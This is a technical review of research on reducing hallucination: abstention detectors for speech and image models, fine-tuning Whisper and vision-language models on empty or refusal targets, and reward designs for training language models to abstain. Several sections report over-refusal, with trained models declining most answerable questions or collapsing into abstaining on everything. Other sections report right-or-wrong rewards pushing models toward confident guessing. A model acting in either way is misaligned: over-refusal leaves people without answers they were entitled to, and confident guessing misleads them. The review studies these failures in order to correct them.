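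Unrelated real images are hard to detect, especially when they are of the right kind. The layer-by-layer score with the blank filter had an AUROC of 0.905 when the wrong picture came from another domain and 0.740 when it came from the same one. For one set of chest X-ray questions, the score was at chance (0.497) on wrong pictures from the same set. This is expected because "Is there a fracture?" fits every chest X-ray equally well. The question doesn't identify the patient, so comparing it with the picture can't show that the X-ray belongs to somebody else. A hospital would need to compare the patient's identity in the two records instead.

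A simpler method, which measures the similarity between question and picture with another encoder, SigLIP, did at least as well as the new layer-by-layer score. It reached 0.908 with the blank filter, compared with 0.880 for the new method. Either check adds little time, since the added steps took about 174 milliseconds, compared with nearly 2.7 seconds for the answering model.

### Choosing a threshold

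The right threshold depends on how harmful each error is. If an invented passage is nine times as harmful as a missed one, then under the rule derived earlier for wrong answers and abstentions, the model should write text only when the probability of speech is above 0.9. That ratio might be justified for medical notes, because a doctor may act on an invented allergy. For live captions, a missed sentence may be the worse error.

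How often silence occurs matters just as much. If the medium version of Whisper processes 1,000 windows of audio, 100 of them without speech, the rates in the table above imply that lowering the no-speech threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 prevents about 16 invented passages and loses about 6 more windows of speech. That is worthwhile unless losing a window is more than 2.8 times as harmful as inventing a passage. If only 10 of the 1,000 windows lack speech, the same change prevents fewer than two inventions and loses between six and seven more windows of speech, so it is worthwhile only if an invention is at least about four times as harmful as a loss. The best threshold for meetings with long gaps could therefore be a poor one for dictation.

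A system can keep segments that fall below the threshold. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* recommends flagging uncertain segments for another transcription or for human review instead of deleting them. A false alarm then takes some of a reviewer's time, but the speech isn't lost.

Companies lose some of these options when they replace Whisper's own decoding program with other software. vLLM, for example, doesn't offer the built-in thresholds, so a company that switches to it can no longer use Whisper's own score to balance invented text against missed speech. Zolkepli writes that voice detectors and phrase lists are lost too, but the company can keep both, because a detector runs before the model and a phrase list runs after it.

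Customers of closed models such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.8 face a similar limit because they have no access to the answering model's hidden states. A probe on those states had an AUROC of 0.903 in the comparison by Miah and colleagues. Customers can still run a separate image encoder, or ask the model to classify the picture before it answers, which scored 0.824 when Miah and colleagues tried it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

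## Training speech and image models to output nothing

Developers can also train the model itself to abstain by giving it examples whose correct output is an empty transcript or a refusal. Two sets of experiments from autumn 2026, one on Whisper and one on image models, show that the result depends heavily on the rest of the training data.

### What filtered transcripts leave out

Developers built many newer speech recognisers by distillation, which here means running Whisper on unlabelled audio and training a new model, the student, on the transcripts. According to Zolkepli, Distil-Whisper and the Japanese Kotoba-Whisper were trained directly on Whisper's transcripts. NVIDIA trained Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3 on Granary, its speech collection in 25 languages, which Zolkepli notes also relies on Whisper's transcripts.

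These projects filter the transcripts before training. If Whisper transcribes ten seconds of music as "thank you for watching", the filter discards the clip along with the transcript, so the student model never learns from it to output nothing. Keeping the clip with an empty transcript would have provided that example. Most such clips never reach the filter, because speech collections rarely keep the stretches without speech.

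Zolkepli concludes that student models inherit Whisper's tendency to output text for silent audio. This is plausible, but Zolkepli didn't test any of these students. Wang and colleagues mention that Distil-Whisper's developers found their model hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings, which suggests the opposite. NVIDIA also added non-speech audio to Canary's training data, so that student was trained on some examples where the correct output was nothing.

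### Thirty-three pairs of Whisper models

Zolkepli tried to fix Whisper itself by fine-tuning 66 versions of large-v3, in 33 pairs. The two models in each pair had the same training settings. Both learned from 27,868 clips of noise, music and room tone with empty transcripts, and from 8,315 clips of Malay or repeated speech with correct transcripts. Only one also learned from 22,845 clips, in 83 languages, of synthetic voices speaking phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", with the spoken phrases as transcripts.

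Most of the runs trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. A number called the rank sets the adapter's size. Three of the 33 pairs retrained all the weights instead.

Adding the spoken phrases made the model write words for fewer voice-free clips in 31 of the 33 pairs, with a median drop of 11.8 percentage points. It raised the share of spoken phrases recovered in 32 pairs, by a median of 18.6 points. It also lowered the average character error rate across 58 languages in 31 pairs. The table shows three of the pairs.

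| Model | Words over voice-free audio | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, English | Character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| rank 16, without phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| rank 16, with phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| rank 64, without phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| rank 64, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
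| rank 128, without phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| rank 128, with phrases | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |

The models trained with the phrases produced less text, even though their training data had fewer examples of silence. Every run used 16,000 clips, of which about 12,300 had empty transcripts in the runs without the phrases and about 7,600 in the runs with them.

Zolkepli picks the rank-64 model trained with phrases as the best. It output words for one of the 42 silent clips, compared with 26 for the original model, but also for almost half of the voice-free clips from real recordings. It belongs to one of the two pairs in which adding the phrases increased output on voice-free audio. Zolkepli reports that the phrases helped in all 30 pairs that kept English word error at or below 4.0%, but that limit excludes this pair. The choice is still reasonable, because the other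 model in the pair, trained without the phrases, recovered only half of the spoken phrases. Among models within the limit that were trained with the phrases, the lowest rate of output on voice-free clips was 61.1%.

All 66 models were worse than the original across the 58 languages. The best had an average character error rate of 38.1%, compared with 30.5% before training. English accuracy barely changed in most runs, so testing only in English would not have revealed the higher error rates. Zolkepli trained each model only briefly and doesn't know whether longer training would restore the lost accuracy.

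### Why empty transcripts alone make a model mute

In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues retrained Whisper's whole decoder on non-speech audio with empty transcripts. It then produced text for 0.01% of non-speech clips, but its word error rate on speech was 100%. Because every correct transcript in training was empty, the model could bring its loss to zero by always choosing the end marker, regardless of the audio.

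Mixing in some speech trains the model to use the audio, but only weakly if most transcripts are empty. In Zolkepli's runs without the phrases, 77% of the transcripts are empty, so a model that decides whether to write anything from that proportion alone has a loss of 0.78 bits on that decision. With the phrases, 47% are empty and the loss rises to almost 1 bit, so using the audio can reduce it by more.

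The kind of speech probably matters too. Without the phrases, the ordinary speech in the mix was all Malay. A model could do well in training by transcribing only sounds that resemble that speech, which would explain why it lost so much accuracy in other languages. Zolkepli did not test this explanation.

Training loss does not reveal the problem. The adapter runs without the phrases produced worse models but ended with a lower median loss (0.322, compared with 0.621 for the runs with them), because an empty transcript is easy to predict.

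It is less certain that the stock phrases themselves were necessary, because adding them also lowered the share of empty transcripts and introduced speech in dozens of new languages. The missing comparison is a run with 22,845 clips of ordinary sentences, spoken by the same synthetic voices in the same languages. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from more varied speech rather than the particular phrases. The recovery test also uses synthetic voices like those in the training data, so part of the improvement may come from training on similar voices.

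### Feed-forward layers or attention heads

Besides attention, each layer of Whisper contains a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Zolkepli compared adapters that changed only the attention with adapters that changed both parts. When the training data included the spoken phrases, changing both led to a lower rate of text output on voice-free audio in all 15 comparisons, by a median of 13.3 points. Adapter size doesn't explain the difference, since an adapter with 14.4 million weights spread over both parts lowered the rate to 69.5%, while one with 62.9 million weights in the attention alone lowered it only to 89.6%. Changing both parts no longer had an advantage when the training data didn't include the phrases.

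Calm-Whisper seems to contradict this. Wang and colleagues retrained just three attention heads per decoder layer, and the resulting model produced text for only 15.51% of the city-sound clips.

Differences in the test clips may explain part of the gap between the results. Wang and colleagues used short city sounds, and the original model transcribed more than half of them as "so". Zolkepli used voice-free clips on which large-v3 had already failed. The counting rules don't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues counted any text and Zolkepli counted only words, so using the same rule for both would widen it.

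Calm-Whisper also had more training. After three passes through its 105 hours of audio, it still wrote text for 69.79% of the clips, and most of the improvement came in the next two passes. The five passes amount to at least 100,000 clips, about six times as many as in each of Zolkepli's runs. Attention-only adapters might therefore have improved with more training.

The most important difference may be how the researchers measured side effects. Wang and colleagues checked accuracy only on LibriSpeech, which is in English. In most of Zolkepli's runs without the phrases, accuracy on LibriSpeech held steady while the model lost phrases and other languages. Calm-Whisper could have the same hidden damage, and so could the training-free method in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, whose speech tests also used only LibriSpeech. Testing Calm-Whisper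 on Zolkepli's clips and the 58 languages would settle much of this.

### A recogniser trained to estimate uncertainty

Another approach is to train a recogniser to estimate how reliable the sound is before transcribing it. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for whispered speech (the title doesn't refer to OpenAI's model). People whisper without vibrating their vocal folds, so a whisper has no pitch and sounds much like noise. A recogniser sensitive enough to catch whispers is therefore also prone to transcribing noise.

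They added a small network to Qwen2-Audio and trained it to predict the pitch of the sound at each moment and to fill in hidden stretches of the encoder's output. A large error in the predicted pitch gives that moment a low confidence. The decoder then uses the confidence when it decides how much attention to pay to each moment t:

attention score = (match between decoder and sound at t) + w × confidence at t

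The model learns the weight w. The network also summarises the whole recording in a single vector, which the decoder receives before it generates any output.

On 1,000 clips of noise, some with very faint speech, this model wrote text for 4.5%. A Qwen2-Audio model with ordinary fine-tuning did so for 35.5%, Fun-ASR for 29.3%, and Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR for 25.2% each. The new model also had a lower character error rate on whispered Chinese, 1.31% compared with 3.98% for the fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, so it didn't reach its lower rate on noise by ignoring faint voices.

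It is unclear how much of the drop in invented text comes from estimating uncertainty, because the training data also included pure noise (1,000 hours for the small network and 200 hours for the later stages). Xu and colleagues credit the summary vector for most of the drop, but when they removed parts of the system, they reported only the error rate on whispers. Training the same model on the same noise without the added network would show whether the network was needed.

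### Four versions of each question

For image models, Ahmed and colleagues built their training method, TIDE, around 3,000 questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, scanned documents and video. Each question appears in four versions:

- with its own image, where the target is the correct answer
- with a black image, where the target is a sentence saying that the image is blank
- with a different image from the same domain, where the target says that the image doesn't show what the question asks about
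- with an image from another domain, where the target is the same as for the previous version

TIDE has two stages. Stage 1 trains only the connector between the image encoder and the language model. For each question, it compares a vector for the text with vectors for five candidate images, one of them correct. If sₖ is the similarity between the question and image k, and s₀ belongs to the correct image, the loss is

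−log( exp(s₀/0.2) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/0.2) )

If the correct image has a similarity of 0.6 and the other four have 0.2, the fraction is about 0.65 and the loss is 0.43. If the model can't tell the images apart, the fraction is one fifth and the loss is 1.61. Stage 1 therefore trains the model to distinguish images, but it has no examples of what to write when the image is wrong.

Stage 2 does that. It trains adapters in the language model on all four versions of each question, with equal weight.

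Ahmed and colleagues applied the same settings to ten base models in 15 training runs. On 1,000 new questions, blank and wrong images led to a mirage 45.0% to 88.2% of the time before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterward. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar material. When they left one domain out of Stage 2 training and tested on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% after training on all ten domains. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy on valid images stayed at about 57%.

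TIDE training also made one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, less sensitive to prompts. Before the training, an instruction to answer directly, without explanation, raised the model's mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. After it, the same instruction raised the rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%.

None of the four versions leaves the image out altogether, so success on black pictures doesn't guarantee success when an upload fails.

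### Which training examples mattered

Ahmed and colleagues then repeated Stage 2 without Stage 1 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using different training examples. The first four numeric columns are mirage rates.

| Training examples | All invalid images | Blank | Same domain | Other domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| valid only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
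| valid and blank | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| valid and same-domain wrong | 30.9% | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| valid and other-domain wrong | 41.1% | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| valid and both kinds of wrong | 12.8% | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| all four versions | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| valid, blank and random wrong | 5.8% | 0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |
| refusals without altered images | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
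| false premises about valid images | 73.9% | 82.2% | 73.2% | 66.4% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning on valid images alone removed the model's already slight tendency to abstain and raised the mirage rate to 96.4%. Developers who fine-tune a model for a particular task, such as reading invoices, may cause this increase without noticing, because accuracy on valid images improves.

Adding blank images to the training data taught the model to decline to answer only when the image was blank. It still answered more than 90% of questions paired with the wrong image. Presumably it learned to recognise a black picture, which does not require reading the question.

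In the most informative run, the training data contained no altered images, and the usual refusal sentence appeared only in response to unanswerable questions about valid pictures. The model learned to refuse, yet its mirage rate was 77.3%, well above the untrained model's. The training questions came from 36 templates that resembled questions about documents. On invalid images, the model still answered about 40% of the questions in the three document and scene-text domains and at least 95% in the other seven. It had learned to refuse based on the question rather than the picture. Two further runs gave similar results. A larger and more varied set of unanswerable questions might work better, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge.

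Randomly chosen wrong images, mostly from other domains, worked as well as the designed mixture, even on same-domain tests. However, accuracy on valid images was 3.4 points lower with the random images.

On this model, adding Stage 1 to Stage 2 barely changed the mirage rate, from 6.1% to 6.0%, and raised false abstention from 22.2% to 29.2%. Stage 1 alone made mirages more common. Adding it to Stage 2 helped slightly on MMStar, where the rate fell from 7.3% to 5.2%. Ahmed and colleagues did not test Stage 2 alone on the other base models, so Stage 1 may matter more there.

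### False abstention and the luck of the seed

The harm from this training varies greatly between runs. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B four times, changing only the seed, the number that determines the random choices during training.

| Run | Mirages, blank | Mirages, other domain | Mirages, same domain | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 73.9% | 23.7% | 37.5% | 2.6% | 47.0% |
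| seed 0 | 1.1% | 6.7% | 35.4% | 3.5% | 52.6% |
| seed 1 | 0% | 0.9% | 15.5% | 23.8% | 46.4% |
| seed 2 | 0% | 1.5% | 15.8% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| seed 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 30.9% | 7.1% | 51.7% |

All four runs nearly eliminated mirages on blank images. But on wrong images from the same domain, seed 0 did hardly better than the untrained model, and seeds 1 and 2 improved only by declining about a quarter of the valid images. The overall mirage rate obscures this because it averages the three kinds of invalid image. The second InternVL3-8B run had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it declined even more valid images, 44.3%.

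Some of this trade-off is probably unavoidable. Like a detector, a trained model can't tell from the question that a chest X-ray belongs to another patient, so it has to either answer for both patients' X-rays or decline both. The remaining mirages were indeed most common in the two chest X-ray domains.

After training, Ahmed and colleagues made refusals more or less likely by adding a fixed number to the first-step score of the token that begins both refusal sentences. On a separate set of questions, this reduced seed 2's false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% and raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. When seeds 0 and 2 had equal false abstention rates, their mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 8.1 before. Most of the difference between those two runs was therefore in how readily they refused, not in how well they recognised bad evidence. The training settings don't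 determine a model's false abstention rate, so anyone who deploys such a model would need to measure and adjust it.

### Checks against people and detectors

The mirage rates depend on an automatic judge, GPT-5.5, which overcounts mirages. Two people labelled 420 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third resolved their disagreements. The judge caught 95.7% of the responses that people called mirages, but only 60.4% of those it flagged were mirages according to the human labels. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

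This affects the measured mirage rates more than the relative improvement. For seed 0, training reduced the rate from 44.8% to 13.9% according to the judge, and from 39.4% to 11.8% according to estimates from human labels, a relative drop of about 70% in both cases.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared training to using detectors that block the untrained model's answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the SigLIP similarity check did as well as TIDE against mirages.

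| Method | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| TIDE, seed 2 | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| SigLIP check | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| probe on the model's activations | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| instruction to abstain | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| asking first whether the image fits | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |

TIDE's advantage is in accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues explain that a detector can only discard answers, while training can also change them. But TIDE's training includes 3,000 correct answers from the same ten domains, and the ablations show that such examples improve accuracy on their own. Some of the advantage may therefore come from these examples rather than from learning to abstain. A fairer comparison would put the SigLIP check in front of a model fine-tuned on valid images.

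Training compares better with a detector on models that produced more mirages before training, because whenever the detector misses a bad image, the untrained model's answer gets through. When both methods wrongly abstained at the same rate, TIDE produced clearly fewer mirages in 9 of 13 comparisons, and the SigLIP check did in one. With a stricter threshold, the SigLIP check produced fewer mirages than TIDE in 11 of 15 runs, but it blocked 25–35% of the valid images.

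### The case for matched examples

In both sets of experiments, training failed when the model could use an easier cue than the evidence to tell which examples to answer and which to decline. Whisper's decoder stopped producing any text when every training transcript was empty. The image model learned to detect black pictures when those were the only invalid ones, and to rely on the question's wording when only the wording varied.

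Matched examples remove these shortcuts. TIDE pairs the same question with valid and invalid pictures, so the question alone doesn't determine whether the model should answer. Zolkepli's spoken phrases work similarly for text, since "thank you for watching" is correct in some clips and wrong in others, and only the sound distinguishes them. Xu and colleagues' whispered speech may have helped for the same reason, because whispers sound like noise but contain words.

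The evidence is stronger for images, where Ahmed and colleagues varied one kind of example at a time. Zolkepli's clips also differ in length. The spoken phrases average about 2 seconds, the noise clips about 7 and the music clips about 29, so a model could partly rely on length to tell them apart. The clips would be more closely matched if each noise recording appeared twice, once unchanged with an empty transcript and once with a voice speaking a stock phrase over it.

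## Training language models to abstain

Developers can label blank pictures and silent clips for refusal before training begins, but the right response to a question about somebody's birthday depends on what the model has learned. To train a model to abstain, developers must first test which questions it can answer correctly.

### Labels from the model's own mistakes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer every training question once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In one variant, the statement of doubt replaces the answer. Another variant sorts the questions without an answer key, by sampling ten answers to each question and marking as unsure the half of the questions whose answers disagree most.

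These labels suit only the model that produced them. If a large model can correctly name the capital of Burkina Faso and a small one can't, the large model should learn to answer and the small one to express doubt. Training each on the other's labels would teach the large model to express doubt about an answer it gets right, and the small one to state a guess with confidence.

The labels also go out of date, because training changes what the model knows. In R-Tuning's main version, an example marked "I am unsure" also contains the correct answer, so a model that learns the answer learns to doubt it at the same time. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) reports that after Llama 3 8B was trained only on questions it already answered reliably, its accuracy rose on 69% of the questions it had previously got right less than half the time. Some of those gains may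 have been too small to make a label wrong, but the paper describes outdated labels as a major cause of over-refusal.

On three sets of unanswerable questions, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with R-Tuning refused to answer 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 18% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. These sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that refused every question would have done just as well.

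A later test suggests that over-refusal can be severe. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on factual questions with their own version of R-Tuning, counting a question as unknown if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the resulting model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions caused no abstentions but also cut accuracy, to 16.3%. The fine-tuning itself seems to have damaged the model's mathematical ability, so many of the abstentions may have been justified.

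### The hallucination tax

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This doesn't require fixed labels. The program always scores the model's current answers, so the scores reflect what the model has learned so far.

Reinforcement finetuning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Most benchmarks create the same incentive. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used this reward to train four open models on competition mathematics. After training, every model refused unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on such questions fell from 30% to 8% on UMWP's simple word problems. AbstentionBench had found a similar difference between reasoning models and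 ordinary ones, but this is stronger evidence because it compares the same model before and after reward-based training.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones from SUM, which they had built with help from the model o3-mini. On these problems, a refusal earned 1 and any answer earned 0. The table compares training without and with the unanswerable problems.

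| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, UMWP | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Refusals, SUM | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Refusals, SelfAware | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

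The two larger models learned to refuse and lost little accuracy on most mathematics tests. (The AMC test has only 40 problems.) The smallest model did not refuse often until 30% of the problems in its training mixture were unanswerable.

The rise in refusals on SelfAware's factual questions is not enough to support Shi and colleagues' further conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. They used only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

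Their reward also explains why too many unanswerable problems can be harmful. Suppose a share u of the training problems is unanswerable, and the model can't tell which kind it has been given. If its answer would be right with probability c on an answerable problem, answering earns (1 − u)c on average and refusing earns u. Answering is better only if

c > u/(1 − u)

This cut-off is 11% with 10% unanswerable problems and 43% with 30%. With 50% it reaches 100%, so the model should refuse whenever it has any doubt about its answer. In the experiments, raising the share of unanswerable problems from 0% to 50% lowered average accuracy on answerable ones from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly changed, perhaps because it could tell answerable from unanswerable problems.

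If a model correctly identifies a problem as answerable, refusing earns no reward, while guessing might earn a reward of 1. This training therefore teaches a model to detect missing information, but not to abstain when a complete problem is too hard.

### What each reward favours

To make a model abstain on hard questions too, the reward has to treat an abstention better than a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues used the simplest version:

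reward = 1 if correct, 0 if abstaining, −1 if wrong

A threshold reward replaces the −1 with −t/(1 − t), the penalty derived earlier for a model that should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds t. A third design asks for an answer with a stated confidence q and penalises the squared error of that confidence. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

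Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering one question correctly and a 70% chance on another. The table shows the average reward for answering each.

| Reward | Answer at 30% | Answer at 70% | Abstain | Behaviour that training reinforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right or wrong | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | answer both |
| three-valued | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | answer only the 70% question |
| threshold of 20% | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0 | answer both |
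| threshold of 80% | −2.50 | −0.50 | 0 | abstain on both |
| 1 for a correct answer or "I don't know" | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | abstain on both |
| squared confidence error, honest confidence | 0.09 | 0.49 | not an option | answer both, stating 30% and 70% |

A model could always earn the maximum under the fifth reward by abstaining, but *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that a model trained with a reward of this kind still answered some questions and abstained on others. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA's factual questions and 27.5% of GPQA's science questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that the easiest way to earn more reward while changing little is to keep confident answers and abstain on the rest. If so, the selectivity depends on limiting how far the model changes, because the reward alone never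 favours answering over abstaining.

### Results with three-valued rewards

Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each sampled answer with the average for the same question. If a model's samples for a question are all either abstentions or wrong answers, a right-or-wrong reward gives them the same score, so the model learns nothing from that question. A three-valued reward scores abstentions above wrong answers, which makes abstaining more likely. When some samples are correct, they score highest, and abstentions on such questions became rarer in the experiment.

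In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty for errors. The table gives their results on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Wei and colleagues' results on CRAG, a set of factual questions for which the model received retrieved documents.

| Model and test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | none | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
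| | R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 59% |
| | right or wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| | three-valued, penalty 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MATH | penalty 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 89% |
| | penalty 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 93% |
| | penalty 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 96% |

The rise in the last column shows that the abstentions weren't random. For every 100 CRAG questions, switching from the right-or-wrong reward to the three-valued one prevented about 20 errors and lost about four correct answers.

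Larger penalties prevent fewer additional errors for each correct answer lost. For every 100 MATH problems, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 prevented only 3.5 more errors and lost about 25 correct answers. The larger penalty is worthwhile only if an error is at least seven times as harmful as a missing answer.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding abstention with −0.5 or 0.5 instead of 0, and concluded that 0 works best. The reward sets the confidence above which the model should answer, which is 25% for −0.5, 50% for 0 and 75% for 0.5. Their test score counts an abstention as 0, which matches the training reward of 0. If it had counted an abstention as half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would have scored highest, by 51.6 to 49.2.

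### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced the version with a squared confidence error, which they call RLCR. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out at

2pq − q²

The expected score is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. Claiming certainty on the 30% question would earn −0.40 on average instead of 0.09.

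Not every scoring rule for confidence has this property. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an honest answer to the 30% question scores 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero scores 0, so it gets the higher reward.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so they also tested the model with missing evidence.

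| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly matched the usual reward's accuracy and was far better calibrated. It was less impressive at ranking answers by how likely they were to be right. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the token probabilities of the model trained with the usual reward. On the six other tests, RLCR scored higher, at 0.68 compared with 0.60. The model doesn't abstain by itself, so software still has to withhold answers that fall below a set confidence level.

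Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show how this reward relates to thresholds. They start with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. They then average this reward over every t from 0 to 1, with the software abstaining whenever its stated confidence q is below t. The result is 2qc − q², where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This equals the RLCR reward, so training for honest confidence is equivalent to training for all thresholds at once.

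Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on mathematics raised its AUROC from 0.715 to 0.902 on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. GPT-5 scored 0.706, although it solved 68% of the problems and the small model solved 39.5%. Of the released models compared, only OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini stated confidences that clearly rose with accuracy. OpenAI may have trained them to do this, but the comparison can't show how.

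### Following a threshold in the prompt

A user might want a model to abstain rarely in a brainstorming session and often in a medical one. Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt isn't enough for models without suitable training. Mohamadi and colleagues stated a penalty of up to 100 points per wrong answer in their prompts to 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to abstain did help, perhaps because recognising a described kind of question is easier than estimating the chance of error.

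Wu and colleagues first tried to train this ability directly, by putting a random threshold in each prompt and using the matching penalty. The model abstained more overall, but about equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO, which subtracts the average reward for a question and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the sampled responses abstain and half are wrong. The wrong answers receive −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%. After the division, the abstentions score +1 and the wrong answers −1 in both cases, so the model can't learn that errors matter more at 90%. The difference is preserved only when the samples for a question include correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which is rare.

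He and colleagues removed the division. Very large penalties then made training unstable, so they multiplied all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. This scaling doesn't affect which questions are worth answering. As the threshold t rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. When they restored the division, the model again ignored the threshold.

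This is good evidence for their diagnosis, though the model fell nine points short of the 90% target. The advantage over RLCR is also unclear. When software applied the same thresholds to an RLCR model's stated confidence, RLCR scored better overall at 4 billion parameters and worse at 30 billion.

### When a model abstains on everything

Heavy penalties for errors can make a model stop answering. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right on 70.1% of the GSM8K problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining score the same on average when the penalty for an error is 2.34 points. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of problems. After training with four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts. Under the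 larger penalty, answering scores better on average when the chance of being right is above about 90%, so an ideal model would have kept answering those problems.

A likely reason is that abstaining is much easier to learn than judging when to abstain. *KARL* (2026) finds that, early in training, models learn to abstain mostly from questions on which every sample is either wrong or an abstention. These questions push the model towards "I don't know" before it has found correct answers. Once it always abstains, every sample earns 0, so the reward provides no learning signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) measured a signal of exactly zero in a collapsed model. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model had also lost almost all its effect, so it couldn't pull the model back.

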